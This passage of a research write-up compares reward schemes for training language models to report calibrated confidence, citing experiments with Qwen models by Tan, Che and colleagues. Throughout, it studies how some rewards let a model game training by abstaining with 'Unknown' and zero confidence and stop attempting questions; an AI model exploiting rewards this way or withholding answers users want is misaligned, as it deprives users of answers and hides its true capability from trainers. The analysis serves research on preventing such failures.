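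Whether this behaviour harms a user depends on their answering threshold. With the doubled Brier weight, giving up earns a higher reward than answering only when confidence is below 50%. A user who weighs an error at least as heavily as a correct answer would discard those answers anyway, so for them "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 is an honest abstention. But a user who wanted the model's best guess no longer gets it. The model may also never learn to solve a question that it has stopped attempting.

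The exploit is also not inevitable. On DeepMath-103K, Qwen3-4B reached 78.7% accuracy when trained with the unsafe combination of correctness and log score, compared with 45.3% for correctness alone. Tan and colleagues point to frequent formatting failures in these runs, so the comparison is weak evidence about the rewards. It does show that an unsafe reward does not necessarily ruin a model that succeeds often enough for honest attempts to earn more reward than the exploit.

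### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues recommend a confidence report as the remedy for models that come to refuse everything. The model always answers during training, and its reward is

α × (1 if correct) + 1 − (y − c)²,

where α is the weight of correctness. Abstention happens only in deployment.

The average push on the reported confidence c is 2(q − c), where q is the probability that the answer is correct. This push does not depend on how often the model answers. If c has fallen to 0.01 for a question that the model gets right 95% of the time, the push is 2 × 0.94 = 1.88, close to its maximum of 2. But a model that has learned to abstain on 99% of its attempts at that question gets almost no push back towards answering.

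They first compared the two designs in a simulation where the model received a weak, medium or strong signal of whether it knew the answer. The error penalty was 4.5, and each model took its more probable choice.

| Signal | Best possible coverage | Coverage with an abstain action | Coverage with a confidence report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.5% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Medium | 25.9% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Strong | 46.9% | 0% | 44.2% |

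With the strong signal, the confidence report earned 97% of the best possible score. A further test showed that using a proper scoring rule does not by itself produce this advantage. When the team made the reward constant for all confidences below the answering threshold, the rule remained weakly proper but gave the model no incentive to adjust confidences within that range. The model's confidences moved to the threshold, and its deployment score never improved and sometimes fell.

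The team then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with α = 2 on the same mixture of hard and easy questions that had led the model to stop answering when it was allowed to abstain. In three runs, coverage rose from 0.47 to between 0.78 and 0.81, accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69, and the Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the 7B model ended with coverage of 0.98, accuracy of 0.94 and a Brier score of 0.05.

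The fall in the Brier score is weaker evidence of better confidence reports than it seems. If the figures describe the same questions, a model that reported its accuracy, 0.69, as its confidence in every answer would score 0.69 × 0.31, or about 0.21. Its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the improvement could come mostly from higher accuracy. The rise in coverage is better evidence because it requires confidence reports above the 0.82 threshold.

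The experiments also leave out an important case, a model that tells users how sure it is. Their confidence scores came instead from a linear probe, a small trained component that reads the model's internal state after the question. Such a probe can judge whether the model is likely to know the answer, but it can't give different confidences to two different answers to the same question. The probe also limited the results, because before training it let through only 47% of answers to questions that the model got right more than 90% of the time. Che and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested confidence stated in words, and they cite evidence that it tracks a model's commitment to an answer more closely than the answer's correctness.

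In Tan and colleagues' experiments, models wrote their confidence as a number. Qwen2.5-3B had an ECE of 0.064 on HotpotQA-Modified when trained with RLCR's reward, compared with 0.551 when trained for correctness alone. But good average calibration is not enough for a strict threshold if the written confidences cluster on a few round numbers, as RLCR's did in Rodriguez and Rohrbach's experiments.

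### Is a correctness weight of 1 enough?

Che and colleagues say that the correctness weight α should be above 1, whereas Tan and colleagues prove that a weight of 1 is safe. The two results are consistent. With the Brier weight fixed at 1, an honest model's expected reward rises with its probability p of being right at a rate of

α − 1 + 2p.

At α = 1 this is 2p, so a model with any chance of success gets a higher reward by improving, as Tan and colleagues require. The incentive disappears only at p = 0, an exception that Che and colleagues want to remove. Their α of 2 gives the same reward, apart from scale and a constant, as one point for correctness with a Brier weight of one half. That reward also meets Tan and colleagues' requirement.

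The exception could matter in training, because a model often starts with questions it almost never gets right. Suppose it has learned to state a confidence of 0 on such a question and then happens to answer correctly. At α = 1 the correct answer earns one point and loses one for its confidence, so it scores the same as a wrong answer with the same confidence. If all eight replies in the group state 0, GRPO gets no signal from the success. Tan and colleagues add a small offset to each confidence, which prevents an exact tie, but the correct answer then leads by only about 0.01. At α = 2 it scores one point more than the others.

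The incentive to improve is also weak on questions where p is just above zero. At p = 0.2, expected reward rises with p at a rate of 0.4 under RLCR's reward, compared with 1 under a reward for correctness alone. The rate is only 0.22 under the harsher reward, which gives c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Setting α = 2 in RLCR's reward raises its rate to 1.4, or 0.7 after halving the reward to put it on the same scale.

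The results for Qwen3-4B fit this ordering. On the HotpotQA-Modified questions without a relevant source, accuracy was 21.3% with correctness alone, 18.9% with RLCR's reward and 18.1% with the harsher one. Across all eight safe rewards that Tan and colleagues tested, accuracy on these questions fell almost steadily as the incentive at p = 0.2 got weaker. On DeepMath-103K, Qwen2.5-3B got 42.4% of the problems right with correctness alone, 40.6% with RLCR's reward and only 26.4% with the harsher one, although all three rewards pass the test. Some of these differences may be noise between runs, but the drop to 26.4% is large. A reward that gives no advantage to wrong answers can still provide too little incentive to learn correct ones, so a correctness weight above 1 is safer when many of the training questions are hard.
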